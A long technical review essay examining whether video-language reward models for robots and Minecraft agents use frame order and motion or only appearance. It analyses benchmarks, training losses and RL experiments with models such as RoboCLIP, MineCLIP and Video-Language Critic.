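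Suppose a model ignores order but recognises objects well. In a batch of 32, it gives the right sentence a score of 10 and the other 31 a score of 0. The fraction is 0.9986 and the loss is 0.0014, so training can improve almost nothing further.

If we add another wrong sentence that describes the same two events in the opposite order, a model that ignores order must also give it a score of 10. The denominator then contains two equal terms, so the fraction cannot exceed one half and the loss cannot fall below log 2, or 0.69, however well the model recognises objects. The loss can go lower only if the model gives the two orders different scores.

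*Verbs in Action* (2023) reports that video-language models derived from CLIP rely heavily on nouns. As a remedy, it proposes having a language model write wrong captions that differ from the correct ones only in the verb.

The same should apply to manner. Training pushes a model to distinguish a gentle push from a slam only if it includes wrong captions or clips that differ from the correct ones in manner alone. Swapping events or reversing clips does not produce such examples. A clip of a drawer being slammed shut, played backwards, shows the drawer being yanked open, which differs from a gentle closing in direction and end state as well as force.

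### What retraining on order achieves

Bagad and colleagues tested their explanation by retraining VideoCLIP on pairs of events with the swapped versions as wrong answers. Accuracy on order rose from 49.6% to 85.7% on the ActivityNet dataset, but only from 48.1% to 66.5% on TEMPO. Training on the same pairs without the swapped versions gave 59.7% and 46.5%, so most of the gain on both datasets came from the swapped versions. On a third dataset, Charades, accuracy was 77.0% with them and 73.5% without. A model can apparently learn order from some datasets just by training on sentences that state it.

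The researchers attribute the weaker result on TEMPO to the shorter time between events, about 6 seconds compared with 59 in ActivityNet. Events a minute apart often differ in scene and objects, which makes them easier to distinguish. When the researchers varied the gap in another dataset, it correlated strongly with difficulty. Robot tasks are at the hard end of this range because an episode may last only seconds and takes place on one table with the same few objects.

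Retraining also gave the models only a limited understanding of time. They did better on questions containing "before" or "after", with scores rising from 49.9% to as much as 58.4% on one benchmark. But when searching for videos of time-dependent actions, they scored about the same as models retrained on ordinary single-event captions.

Wang and colleagues kept the original models frozen and trained a small module on their internal features. Ordinary contrastive training on the benchmark's training clips raised InternVideo's average over the four tests from 51.3% to 67.7%. Adding antonym captions and reversed clips raised it to 85.9%, close to the human average of 89%. On reversed Something-Something clips, InternVideo improved from 48.3% to 87.4%, but CLIP-ViP improved only from 53.6% to 66.0%, perhaps because such a module cannot recover information that the frozen features lack.

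For training on reversed clips, Wang and colleagues used only clips in which an image model found a clear difference between the first and second halves. This is sensible, because a reversed clip of wiping would only confuse the training. But in the remaining clips, a model can also detect reversal by checking which half fits the caption better and whether that half comes last. InternVideo's 87.4% on reversal therefore shows that it is sensitive to order, but does not show that it is sensitive to motion.

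### Where current multimodal models stand

The video-language models of 2025 and 2026 are mostly large language models that accept video and answer questions in words. Their scores on ordinary benchmarks are a poor measure of whether they use the order of frames. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 115 video benchmarks. On the 51 where it tested shuffling, models typically kept 96% of their accuracy with the frames out of order, although that includes what they would get by guessing. They kept 78% when shown only a contiguous tenth of the video. Accuracy with one frame came within five points of accuracy with the full video on only 8 of 78 benchmarks, so seeing several frames usually helps, even when their order does not.

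Fifteen of the benchmarks are meant to test temporal reasoning, and seven of those could not be solved with any of the simpler shortcuts, such as guessing from the question or reading captions of the frames. Shuffling the frames reduced models' accuracy by at least a quarter on six of the seven.

The strictest tests use pairs of videos with the same scene and objects but different correct answers. A model that gives the same answer to both gets no credit. According to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), the best model scored 40.2% on one such benchmark, Minimal Video Pairs, compared with 92.9% for humans and 25% for random guessing.

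*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 pairs of videos, each with two questions whose answers flip between the videos. A model has to answer both questions correctly for both videos, which guessing achieves 6.3% of the time. Humans scored 98.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 48.2% and GPT-5 46.3%.

One third of TimeBlind comes close to testing manner. It covers attributes of an event such as its speed, force and size of movement, along with direction, duration and repetition. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.3% on this third and GPT-5 scored 32.4%. On questions about which event took place, they scored 49.5% and 58.3%. The models received one frame per second, which could easily miss the difference between a push and a slam. Li and colleagues report that more frames or more reasoning helped little; GPT-5 gained 3.3 points.

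In May 2026, Du, Liu and colleagues published newer scores in *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning*. Their benchmark, DyBench, has 1,507 pairs of clips, which fall into three types. Reversal pairs contain a clip and the same clip played backwards, such as a door opening and closing. In pairs that test direction of movement, the second clip is usually a mirror image of the first. In pairs that test event order, the second clip joins the same two segments in the opposite order. The table gives the share of pairs for which each model got both answers right, along with the researchers' own results on TimeBlind.

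| | Reversal | Direction of movement | Event order | TimeBlind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 66.0% | 9.6% | 57.0% | 27.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 92.3% | 36.8% | 84.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.8% | 18.2% | 59.7% | 27.8% |
| Guessing | 11.1% | 6.3% | 25.0% | 6.3% |

The TimeBlind results depend on the set-up. Li and colleagues had measured 19.7% for the same Qwen model. Developers have since released newer models, so the gap with human performance may be smaller now.

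In 2023, leading models could not tell a clip from its reversal. Gemini-3.1-Pro clearly uses frame order, because its overall score on DyBench falls from 71.7% to 7.7% when the frames are shuffled and to 6.8% when it is given a single random frame.

How it uses order is less clear. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, describes pairs of near-identical videos as a way to block solutions that depend only on appearance. This works for a model that treats frames as an unordered set, but a model that knows which frame came last can still solve a reversal pair from how the clip ends. The end state helps less with direction of movement, where every frame of one clip is a mirror image of a frame in the other, and Gemini-3.1-Pro's score drops to 36.8% on those pairs. Confusion between left and right could explain part of the drop, but the pattern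 fits a model that compares scenes at different times better than it follows movement between them.

Expectations about what usually happens also seem to help models. GPT-5.1 was right on 76.7% of DyBench's unaltered clips and 63.7% of all clips. Half the clips are unaltered, so it was right on only about 51% of the altered ones.

### Rewarding a video model for right answers

Many developers now use reinforcement learning to improve video models themselves. The model answers a question about a video several times and gets a reward for each correct answer. If a single frame is enough to answer the question, a model that looks only at that frame earns the full reward, so this training, like contrastive training, doesn't require the model to learn the order of events.

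An obvious fix is to add a bonus when the model does better with the frames in order than with them shuffled, but Du and colleagues point out that GRPO, a common training algorithm, can cancel this bonus. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If half the answers are correct and the rewards are 1 and 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the results are +1 and −1. Adding a bonus of 0.3 to every correct answer raises both the average and the standard deviation to 0.65, so the results are still +1 and −1. In their experiments, a method with this bonus still beat plain GRPO by about two points on DyBench, so the cancellation may not be complete in practice.

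The paper's own method, CRPO, has the video model answer each question about both the original video and a reversed or mirrored copy. A language model decides beforehand, from the text alone, whether the alteration should change the answer. On a reversed copy, for example, the video model earns a reward for changing its answer about whether a door opens or closes, and for keeping its answer about the door's colour.

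| Qwen3-VL-8B | Reversal | Direction of movement | Event order | TimeBlind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70.8% | 18.2% | 59.7% | 27.8% |
| After plain GRPO | 71.8% | 17.6% | 66.3% | 30.5% |
| After CRPO | 81.5% | 19.8% | 70.5% | 36.0% |

Accuracy on event order rose even though CRPO never swaps segments in training, which suggests that the model learned more than how to spot the specific alterations it was trained on. Accuracy on direction of movement hardly improved, even though the training included mirrored copies.

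Other results with reversed clips are mixed. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) introduced ArrowRL, which penalises a model for answering as it would if the video ran backwards. ArrowRL made Qwen2-VL-7B 21.0% better at telling which of two segments runs in reverse. When Du and colleagues applied ArrowRL to Qwen3-VL-8B, the model scored 52.2% on DyBench, no better than the 52.4% it scored with plain GRPO.

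### From these tests to a robot's reward

Most of these tests use videos of people, and what a model learns about action in one kind of video may not carry over to another. Wang and colleagues trained their module on Something-Something and then applied it to Moments in Time, a varied collection that includes film clips and cartoons. The original InternVideo named the right action in 23.3% of clips, and the module alone in 4.3%. Combining the module's features with InternVideo's gave 21.6%, and adding the two systems' predictions together gave 23.9%. A simulated robot arm may differ from human hands at least as much as these collections differ from each other. Minimal Video Pairs includes robot videos, but its overall score does not show how models do on them.

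RoboCLIP's text encoder ignores word order, so RoboCLIP would score at chance on the circles test even with a perfect video encoder. That result would not be evidence about a reward that uses a demonstration instead of text.

Accuracy on paired tests measures how often a model scores the right video higher, but not by how much. For a reward, the margin also matters. A model that gives a video of a closing drawer 0.301 and the reversed clip 0.300 passes the reversal test, but that difference would be useless as a reward if a small shift in the gripper's position changed the score by 0.05.

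The wrong videos in these tests also differ from a robot's failed attempts. A robot learning to close a drawer usually fails by missing the handle, stopping halfway or waving its arm in front of the drawer. Its failures rarely look like a video of a drawer closing played in reverse, so a model that always prefers a clip to its reversal might still rank them wrongly.

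## Tests of reward models on recorded attempts

Researchers can test a reward model more directly by having it score recordings of successful and failed attempts at a task, then checking whether the successful ones score higher. No agent trains on the scores, so the learning algorithm and lucky exploration can't affect the result. The result still depends on how the successful and failed recordings differ. If the task is to close a drawer and every failed attempt leaves it open, a model can get a perfect result from the last frame alone, and the test doesn't show whether its scores reflect how the agent moved.

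### Task descriptions against Meta-World videos

RoboCLIP's network was trained on videos of people, so Sontakke and colleagues tested whether it could match videos of a simulated robot to task descriptions. For each of a set of Meta-World tasks, they recorded ten videos with varying amounts of task reward and compared them with the descriptions of all the tasks. The highest scores mostly came from pairing a task's videos with its own description.

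The paper describes this grid in two ways, which have different implications. According to the caption, each cell holds the similarity between the embeddings of the videos and of the description. If so, a model that recognises only objects could produce the whole diagonal, because a drawer, a door and a button look different in any frame. For example, a model that scored 1 when the video contained the object named in the text, and 0 otherwise, would produce a perfect grid. It would also give all ten drawer videos the same score, whether the arm closes the drawer or never touches it.

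In the main text, each cell instead holds the correlation between the RoboCLIP score and the task reward. This would be more informative because the videos of one task show the same objects. A model that recognises only objects would give them all the same score, which could not correlate with the task reward. A high value on the diagonal would mean that the score rises with progress. But progress on these tasks mostly shows in the positions of the object and the gripper, which are visible in still frames. Isolating motion would require tasks that share an object, such as opening and closing the same drawer, and even those end differently.

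### Good and bad recordings from Minecraft

MineCLIP's developers tested it on four Minecraft tasks for which the game has no success signal. For each task, human judges put together 100 successful and 100 failed recordings. MineCLIP scored each recording step by step, and the developers averaged its scores. A clustering algorithm then split the 200 averages into two groups, and the midpoint between the groups' centres became the threshold between success and failure.

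F1 measures agreement with the human labels and equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). TP is the number of successes the model classified as successes, FP the number of failures it classified as successes, and FN the number of successes it classified as failures. A classifier that makes no mistakes scores 100%.

| Task | MineCLIP with attention | MineCLIP with averaging | CLIP without Minecraft training |
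|---|---|---|---|
| Find a portal | 98.7% | 100% | 48.7% |
| Find an ocean | 100% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Dig a hole | 99.4% | 100% | 80.6% |
| Lay carpet | 97.4% | 98.4% | 54.1% |

The averaging version matched or beat the attention version on every task. Its lead is small, since 98.4% and 97.4% correspond to about three and five mistakes in 200 recordings. The averaging version does not use the order of the frames in its window, and taking the mean over the recording discards the order of the windows too. It must therefore separate successes from failures by what the frames look like, such as open water or a carpeted floor. For oceans, even a still-image model that had never trained on Minecraft was almost always right.

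The attention version may still use order, but these four tasks cannot reveal whether it does.

The same researchers also labelled 50 YouTube clips for each of five more complex activities. The attention version had the higher F1 score for building a house (63.7% against 37.4%), a fence (91.4% against 83.1%) and a farm (78.7% against 73.4%). The averaging version scored higher for building a swimming pool (94.7% against 85.0%) and riding a minecart (96.9% against 95.9%). Riding is the only one of the five activities that consists of motion, yet the averaging version did better on it despite ignoring frame order, presumably because a cart on rails is easy to recognise in a still. The result for houses is the best sign that attention helps, but the gain need not come from using frame order, since the attention layers can also give more weight to the most revealing frames.

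### A reward for having the target in view

Appearance may be a poor guide to how far an unfinished task has progressed, even if it is enough to judge a finished one. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (Jiang, Yue and colleagues, 2023) reports that MineCLIP gives a similarly high reward whenever the target is in view. An agent hunting a cow would then get about the same reward for looking at the cow from a distance as for catching up with it.

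Their model, CLIP4MC, uses the target's apparent size as a stand-in for how much of the task is complete. The reasoning is that an agent usually has to approach a target before it can do anything to it, and the target looks larger as the agent gets closer. A modified MineCLIP locates the target in each training video and measures the box around it. If the box is small, training sometimes swaps the video with a wrong one, so that the model learns to match it less closely to its caption. The probability of a swap is

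P = 0.5 × max(0, 1 − size / threshold)

If the threshold were 10% of the image, a video in which the cow fills 5% would be swapped with probability 0.25, and a video in which it fills 10% or more would never be swapped. Jiang and colleagues first tried giving videos with small targets less weight in training. That didn't work because the model still learned to separate right pairs from wrong ones.

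To check the effect, they took 5,000 steps of cow hunting and compared the reward with the logarithm of the cow's apparent size, after adding a small constant. The correlation was 0.81 for CLIP4MC, 0.66 for a MineCLIP retrained on the same cleaned-up videos, and 0.62 for the original MineCLIP. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line fit on size accounts for 66% of the variation in CLIP4MC's reward and 38% in the original MineCLIP's, so MineCLIP's reward already depended partly on distance.

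Agents trained with CLIP4MC succeeded in 39.8% of cow hunts, compared with 17.3% for those trained with the retrained MineCLIP and 11.6% for those trained with the original. The original's developers had reported 83.5% with a different training set-up. Agents trained with CLIP4MC also did better at hunting sheep, pigs and chickens, though each average covers only four training runs and some margins of error are wide. The three rewards gave similar results for milking cows and shearing sheep, which involve less chasing.

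However, the remedy is still an appearance cue. A single frame shows how large the cow looks, so an agent that walks up to the cow and stands there would score well without attacking it. The improvement in hunting shows that a more graded appearance cue makes a better reward for pursuit, but it isn't evidence that CLIP4MC responds to the agent's movements.

### Same start, different outcome

Tests are stricter when the good and bad recordings contain the same objects. In the 19 test cases that Alakuijala and colleagues used for Video-Language Critic, the recordings show the same objects and differ only in which one the robot grasps.

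Accuracy on the 19 cases ranged from about 52% for the simplest designs to 88% for the best, except for one variant that scored 44%. The table shows the effect of two changes to the training data on two networks, one that embeds video and text separately and one that processes them together.

| Change to the training data | Separate embeddings | Joint reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 52.6% |
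| Randomly altered images | 62.1% | 72.6% |
| Randomised choice of frames | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| Both | 60.0% | 80.0% |

The largest single gain, 20 percentage points, came from altering the images, which helps a network recognise objects under varied conditions but does not teach it about order. Joint reading with the ranking term reached 88%, but it would probably do worse on new cases because the researchers used these 19 cases to choose among the designs.

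A second test used Meta-World tasks that were absent from Video-Language Critic's training. For each of 50 starting scenes per task, the researchers generated one correct execution and five wrong ones, and checked whether each reward model scored the correct one highest. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Video-Language Critic was right 80% of the time and RoboCLIP 46%. LOReL, an earlier reward model that receives only the first and last frames, was right 36% of the time.

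Video-Language Critic's accuracy ranged from 20% to 100% across the twelve tasks and task stages in the test, and RoboCLIP did better on two of them. On two others, RoboCLIP was right only 4% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time, so on those tasks RoboCLIP's score consistently favoured a wrong attempt and would lead an agent trained on it away from the goal.

The researchers produced the wrong executions by giving the gripper random target positions. This also left the scene in a different final state, so a model could pick the right video from the last frame. The test therefore shows that Video-Language Critic can connect a sentence with the correct outcome when the objects are the same in every video, but not whether it uses the movement leading to that outcome.

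LOReL may have scored low because the first and last frames are not enough, or because it had a different training objective. In *WorldGym* (2025), GPT-4o judged the success of robot attempts much less accurately from the first and last frames than from the whole video. But the researchers were also improving their instructions to GPT-4o between the two tests, and extra frames can help simply by giving a clearer view of an object that the arm hides at the end.

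### Learning from failed attempts

The videos used as negative examples in training affect which failures a model can recognise. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adapt2Reward* that human video collections rarely include failures. A model trained on them may distinguish closing a drawer from opening one but miss an attempt that leaves the drawer half closed, or one in which the arm closes the drawer and then accidentally pulls it open again.

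Adapt2Reward starts from the four-frame version of Singularity and adds robot videos, half of them failures. A network trained simply to output 1 for success and 0 for failure can learn to give high scores to the successes in its training set and low scores to everything else, including successes at new tasks. Yang and colleagues instead group the failures of each task into three clusters of similar videos and train a separate "failure prompt" for each cluster. A failure prompt is a short string of learned numbers that the model places before the task description. A successful video has to match the plain description better than any version with a failure prompt, while a failed video has to match the version for its own cluster.

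For closing a drawer, the clusters were easy to interpret. In one, most arms moved about without touching the drawer; in another, most closed it and reopened it; and in the third, most lined up with it but didn't finish closing it.

Yang and colleagues tested Adapt2Reward's scores by using them for planning. A separate network predicts videos of what would happen under many random sequences of actions, the reward model scores the videos, and the robot carries out the sequence with the highest score. This is close to a test on recordings, because success depends mainly on how well the reward model ranks the predicted videos. On four tasks for which the model had no robot videos in training, the robot succeeded 69.3% of the time with the best version of Adapt2Reward. Under the same conditions, it succeeded 38.8% of the time with LIV, which scores single images, and 31.9% with DVD, which compares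 the robot's video with a human demonstration. With randomly chosen actions, it succeeded 15.3% of the time.

LIV and DVD didn't learn from failures, but they also differ from Adapt2Reward in other ways, so comparing them with it doesn't isolate the effect of learning from failures. The more relevant test removes the failures from Adapt2Reward's own training, which lowered success substantially. Training with a plain success-or-failure output worked better than using no failures but worse than using the prompts, and the resulting model gave high scores to some failed attempts on a new task. Combining random failures with near misses worked better than using either alone.

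In all four tasks, success depends on where the object is in the last frame. Even the attempt that closes the drawer and reopens it ends with the drawer open, and a model that receives four frames from a 60-frame video may miss the moment it was shut. Training on the failure videos thus helps the model judge the final position more precisely, which is useful but doesn't require sensitivity to motion.

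### Reversed and shuffled videos

Several teams have trained reward models, including LOReL and the later ReWiND, on reversed videos of successes in place of real failures, because the reversed videos are easier to obtain. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that a real setback, such as dropping a cup, happens forwards in time.

A reversed success also contains only frames from a success, so it never shows a cup in the wrong place. In an experiment in *SOLE-R1* (2026), a reward model trained only on expert videos and their reversals gave too much credit to scenes that merely looked close to the goal. Agents exploited this far more often than when the reward model was trained on the full data.

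Shuffling is used in tests as well as in training. GVL gives a general vision-language model, without retraining it, the frames of a robot video in random order and prompts it to estimate how complete the task is in each. The random order prevents the model from simply assigning higher numbers to later frames. Liang and colleagues tried GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash on successful attempts, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.788 with the frames' true times.

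Shuffling the frames destroys the movement between neighbouring ones, so the model must work out the stage of the task from what each frame shows. A high correlation therefore measures how much still frames reveal about progress.

A test of order sensitivity would instead check whether shuffling lowers a model's score for the video as a whole. *IsoVRBench* (2026) includes a test with shuffled frames, but for a different kind of reward model, which developers use to rate AI-generated videos. Two of its nine models scored 53.1% and 48.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model's rank on five established benchmarks did not reliably predict its rank on this test, with correlations between −0.15 and +0.37. In the benchmarks that compare generated videos, the preferred video often depends on which generator made it, and a predictor based only on the generator can beat most of the reward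 models.

### Real attempts that go wrong partway

Liang and colleagues also built RRM-Bench-1K, a set of 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Annotators marked when each part of a task was completed and when it was undone. If a robot puts books on a shelf and then knocks the shelf over, the correct score rises and then drops to zero. The benchmark covers 27 evaluators, counting different sizes of the same model separately. These include several successors of RoboCLIP, MineCLIP and Video-Language Critic, but not those three models themselves.

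One test divides the videos into one-second steps and checks whether the score moves in the right direction on each step. The table compares the results with a common measure of reward models, the correlation between score and elapsed time on successful attempts. As a baseline, the table also includes a clock that ignores the video.

| Evaluator | Correlation with time | Share of real falls detected | Share of predicted falls that were real |
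|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0% | None predicted |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 4.4% | 20.9% |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 26.3% | 18.1% |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 26.8% | 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole video | 0.929 | 23.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 0.898 | 24.4% | 73.6% |

The clock gets a perfect correlation on this common measure, so the measure cannot distinguish a model that follows the task from one whose scores simply rise with time. On attempts that had a setback or ended incomplete, nearly two thirds of the evaluators gave scores that usually tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

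*RoboReward* (2026) ranked the two versions of its model first and fourth of 22 models at grading robot attempts. The model's training data included successes that the researchers had cut short or paired with the wrong instruction. Its grading instructions, reproduced in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), ask for a grade from 1 to 5 based only on the final state. On RRM-Bench-1K, RoboReward was among the best at identifying completed attempts but detected the fewest falls of any specialised model. Liang and colleagues attribute the missed falls partly to the five grades, which are too coarse to register most changes.

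A single example can make a model look more responsive than it is. In one example from *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), the model's estimate of progress drops sharply when a person moves the slot into which a robot is about to insert an object. On RRM-Bench-1K, however, the 3-billion-parameter version of the model detected only 40% of falls in progress, and only 13.5% of the falls it predicted were real.

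Detection also depends on the kind of mistake. General models such as GPT-6.1 Sol detected dropped objects much more often than objects placed in the wrong location. A drop looks like a setback in any task, but a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model compares the location with the instruction.

In some of the benchmark's failed attempts, the robot makes the right motion without getting the right result, like the arm that waves in front of a closed drawer. It wipes the table with an empty gripper, or presses a switch that doesn't flip. Liang and colleagues grouped these attempts with ones that broke the instruction, for example by using the wrong object. Three evaluators, including VLAC-Cut, each scored at least half of the failures in this group as high as a typical success. Three others, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Robometer, scored few of them that high. A reward model can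 therefore give credit for task-like activity even when the ending is wrong, which is the opposite of judging only by the ending.

Such credit doesn't prove that a model detects motion, because a still frame of a gripper over a table also looks like wiping. The direction test doesn't prove it either. GPT-6.1 Sol got the highest F1 score in the study, 0.632 averaged over rises and falls, when it received only two images from a video and had to say whether the task had advanced between them. With the whole video, it scored 0.553. Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better with the whole video (0.624) than with two images (0.603). Two images were about as useful as the whole video, so the direction test mainly measures how well a model compares states of the task, regardless of the movement between them.

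## Training experiments that swap video for images or remove order

A reward model that ranks recordings correctly can still be a poor reward. During training, the agent produces videos unlike those in the test set and keeps whatever behaviour scores best, even if it exploits the model's mistakes. Researchers can test more directly whether video matters by training some agents on a video reward and others on a version that uses images instead or ignores the order of the frames, then comparing what the agents learn.

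This comparison isolates the effect of video only if nothing else changes, which is hard to arrange. A model that scores still images is usually a different network trained on different data. Its scores may also vary over a different range, and that alone can change how well an agent learns. Chance also affects training experiments more than tests on recordings. When two training runs differ only in their random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, one can end in near-complete success and the other in near-complete failure. Most of the experiments below used three to ten seeds.

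### RoboCLIP with only the last frame

Sontakke and colleagues replaced RoboCLIP's video network with CLIP. At the end of each episode, the agent's reward was the similarity CLIP computed between the last frame and a text description of the task. They report that this reward provided no useful signal, and that the agents performed very poorly before any further training on the task reward. They say this is because CLIP recognises the objects in a frame but has no information about motion or whether the task is complete.

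This is the result that most directly favours video, but video was not the only thing that changed. CLIP is a different network from S3D and was trained on still images instead of narrated videos. The form of the task specification apparently changed too. CLIP was given a sentence, while a related experiment with an untrained S3D used a video of the robot doing the task in Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen with a kettle and cabinets.

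The switch to a sentence could explain the failure by itself. Sontakke and colleagues used demonstrations instead of text in the kitchen because they expect text to work only where the simulator looks enough like the network's training data, and the kitchen matches poorly. S3D might therefore have failed there too if given a sentence. CLIP might have done better with the last frame of the demonstration, since comparing two pictures of the same kitchen doesn't require matching a picture to words. Sontakke and colleagues report neither combination.

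Missing information about motion also doesn't explain this failure well. The task reward in the kitchen rises as the kettle or cabinet door gets closer to its goal position, and the last frame shows where the object is. CLIP received most of the information needed for judging success by that measure, but its score evidently didn't reflect that information. Other CLIP models might have done better, since the choice of model determined whether training succeeded when Rocamonde and colleagues taught a humanoid to kneel.

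A cleaner experiment would keep S3D and the demonstration the same and change only the video of the agent. Repeating the last frame 32 times would remove all movement, while shuffling the frames would remove their order but keep their content. If agents learned as well from the repeated frame as from the original video, the end state would be enough for learning. However, S3D never trained on frozen or shuffled clips, so it might score them erratically.

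RoboCLIP's own results are also harder to interpret because Sontakke and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps and then used the task reward to pick the best version of the agent. The reported performance therefore depends partly on information that the video score doesn't provide.

### MineCLIP with and without attention

The comparison between the two versions of MineCLIP is better controlled. They share an image encoder and training videos, and the agents trained on their rewards have the same architecture. One version combines the 16 frames by averaging, which discards their order, and the other uses attention.

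The MineCLIP paper split twelve tasks into three groups of four and trained one agent per group on all four tasks. It repeated this with three seeds and tested each agent in 200 episodes per task. The table shows success rates and their spread across seeds, omitting two monsters that agents trained on either version almost never defeated.

| Task | Attention | Averaging | Success signal only |
|---|---|---|---|
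| Milk a cow | 64.5% ± 37.1 | 6.5% ± 3.5 | 0.0% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% ± 7.1 | 0.0% | 0.3% ± 0.4 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% ± 9.1 | 0.6% ± 0.2 | 0.0% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% ± 4.1 | 0.0% | 0.3% ± 0.4 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% ± 13.0 | 60.1% ± 42.5 | 47.8% ± 33.8 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3% ± 10.6 | 72.3% ± 6.4 | 8.8% ± 12.4 |
| Find a portal | 37.4% ± 40.8 | 89.8% ± 5.7 | Not available |
| Find an ocean | 33.4% ± 45.6 | 54.3% ± 40.7 | Not available |
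| Dig a hole | 91.6% ± 5.9 | 88.1% ± 13.3 | Not available |
| Lay carpet | 97.6% ± 1.9 | 98.8% ± 1.0 | Not available |

Attention did far better than averaging on the animal tasks, but averaging did better on the zombie and portal tasks. The zombie result would be surprising if sensitivity to movement explained the difference, because fighting a zombie involves at least as much movement as milking a cow.

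Some of the averages are a poor guide to a typical run. For milking, success rates of 91%, 91% and 12% would give about the average and spread in the table. The results for the four animal tasks are also not independent, because the same three agents produced all the results in a column. An agent that never learned to approach animals would do badly on all four tasks.

Still, the attention version succeeded at hunting cows 83.5% of the time, with a spread of 7.1, against zero for the averaging version. That gap is unlikely to be chance, so the attention version was a better reward for this task, but the result doesn't show that frame order was the reason. The attention layers may have helped by giving more weight to the most revealing frames. Averaging may also produce probabilities that suit the chosen reward formula less well, and a poor formula alone reduced the attention version's success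 at hunting cows to zero.

Changing the training procedure had similarly large effects. The developers later trained a single agent on all twelve tasks by having it imitate successful attempts from the earlier training. Its success rate rose from 12.1% to 73.5% for shearing sheep and from 37.4% to 99.1% for finding a portal, but fell from 83.5% to 46.8% for hunting cows.

Minecraft has no success signal for the last four tasks in the table, including finding a portal, so the attention version of MineCLIP was also used to judge success. That should favour the agents trained on it, but the agents trained on the averaging version did much better at finding a portal. Finding a portal doesn't seem to require the order of frames, and a simpler reward may just have been easier to learn from.

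Shuffling the attention version's frames during training would show whether frame order affects the agents. The developers compared only the two ways of merging frames.

### One frame, two frames or twelve

Alakuijala and colleagues tested Video-Language Critic on 25 Meta-World tasks that an agent can learn reliably from the benchmark's hand-written reward. For each task, they recorded how much training an agent with that reward needed to reach 98% success, then measured how often their own agents succeeded after the same amount of training. The resulting percentages mostly measure how fast the agents learned.

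Agents trained with only a success signal averaged a 58% success rate. Adding the score of a Video-Language Critic trained on videos of all 50 Meta-World tasks raised this to 78%. A version trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of real-robot videos, raised the average from 58% to 63%, with a margin of 4 points on each figure. The critic clearly helps when trained on videos of the same simulated robot, but these results don't show which properties of the videos it uses.

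In a comparison with other reward models, each model was trained on videos of 40 tasks and tested on six tasks it had not seen. All agents also received the success signal.

| Added reward | Frames used | Two easy tasks | Four hard tasks | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-Language Critic | 12 | 58% ± 22 | 79% ± 8 | 72% ± 11 |
| LOReL | 2 (first and last) | 57% ± 21 | 60% ± 6 | 59% ± 9 |
| RoboCLIP | 32 | 46% ± 26 | 51% ± 11 | 50% ± 12 |
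| None | None | 39% ± 12 | 42% ± 10 | 41% ± 8 |
| LIV | 1 | 30% ± 10 | 63% ± 5 | 39% ± 11 |

LIV's overall figure of 39% doesn't match its other two figures. Averaging 30% on two tasks and 63% on the four hard tasks gives 52%. The 63% may be a misprint for 43%, which would give 39% overall. At 39%, adding LIV's single-image score brought no benefit, but at 52%, LIV did about as well as RoboCLIP, which uses a video of the whole episode.

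The comparison with LOReL is more informative because Alakuijala and colleagues rebuilt LOReL with their own network and training settings, so that its older design would not be a handicap. But the two models still differ in more than the number of frames. LOReL learns to classify attempts as successes or failures, using reversed videos as examples of failure, while Video-Language Critic learns to match videos with captions and to give rising scores as a task progresses. Either difference could explain the 13-point gap, and even with ten seeds per model, the error margins are nearly as wide as the gap.

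More frames don't automatically make a better reward. RoboCLIP received 32 frames and had trained on the same 40 tasks, yet its agents did no better than those of the two-frame model. One likely reason is that RoboCLIP rewards the agent only once per episode.

Training Video-Language Critic on one, two and twelve frames with the same loss would isolate the video's contribution. Even if twelve frames worked clearly better, the reward might not be capturing how the task is performed, since extra frames can also help by showing an object that the arm hides at the end.

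### Turning a video's score into a reward for each moment

Luo and colleagues designed Multi-View Video Reward Shaping (MVR) for tasks such as running, where scoring single images encourages the agent to hold still in a good pose. MVR scores videos with ViCLIP, a frozen video-language model. Scoring at every step would be too slow over ten million training steps, so ViCLIP scores only one episode in nine, in 64-frame segments. The camera films each of these episodes from one of four randomly chosen directions.

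A small network learns from these scores the relevance f(s) of each state s, where a state is the simulator's record of the robot at one moment. The agent's reward then comes from this network, without further rendering.

ViCLIP provides one score per segment, but the agent needs a reward for each state. Luo and colleagues bridge this gap by comparing pairs of segments. Let ψ and ψ′ be ViCLIP's scores for two segments, let F and F′ be the average relevance of the states in each, and let σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the network so that

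σ(F − F′) ≈ σ(ψ − ψ′)

Suppose ViCLIP scores one segment 0.5 and another 0.1. The probability that the first fits the task better is then σ(0.4) = 0.60, and the training loss is lowest when the average relevance of their states also differs by 0.4. A second loss term encourages two sequences of states to have similar embeddings when ViCLIP scores their videos as similar, which reduces the influence of the camera angle.

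This method can transfer some information about movement from videos to single states. For example, ViCLIP might give high scores to videos of a robot running and low scores to videos of one frozen in mid-stride. Both contain the mid-stride pose, but only the running videos contain the poses between strides, so those poses gain relevance. This gives the agent an incentive to pass through all the poses of a run instead of holding one.

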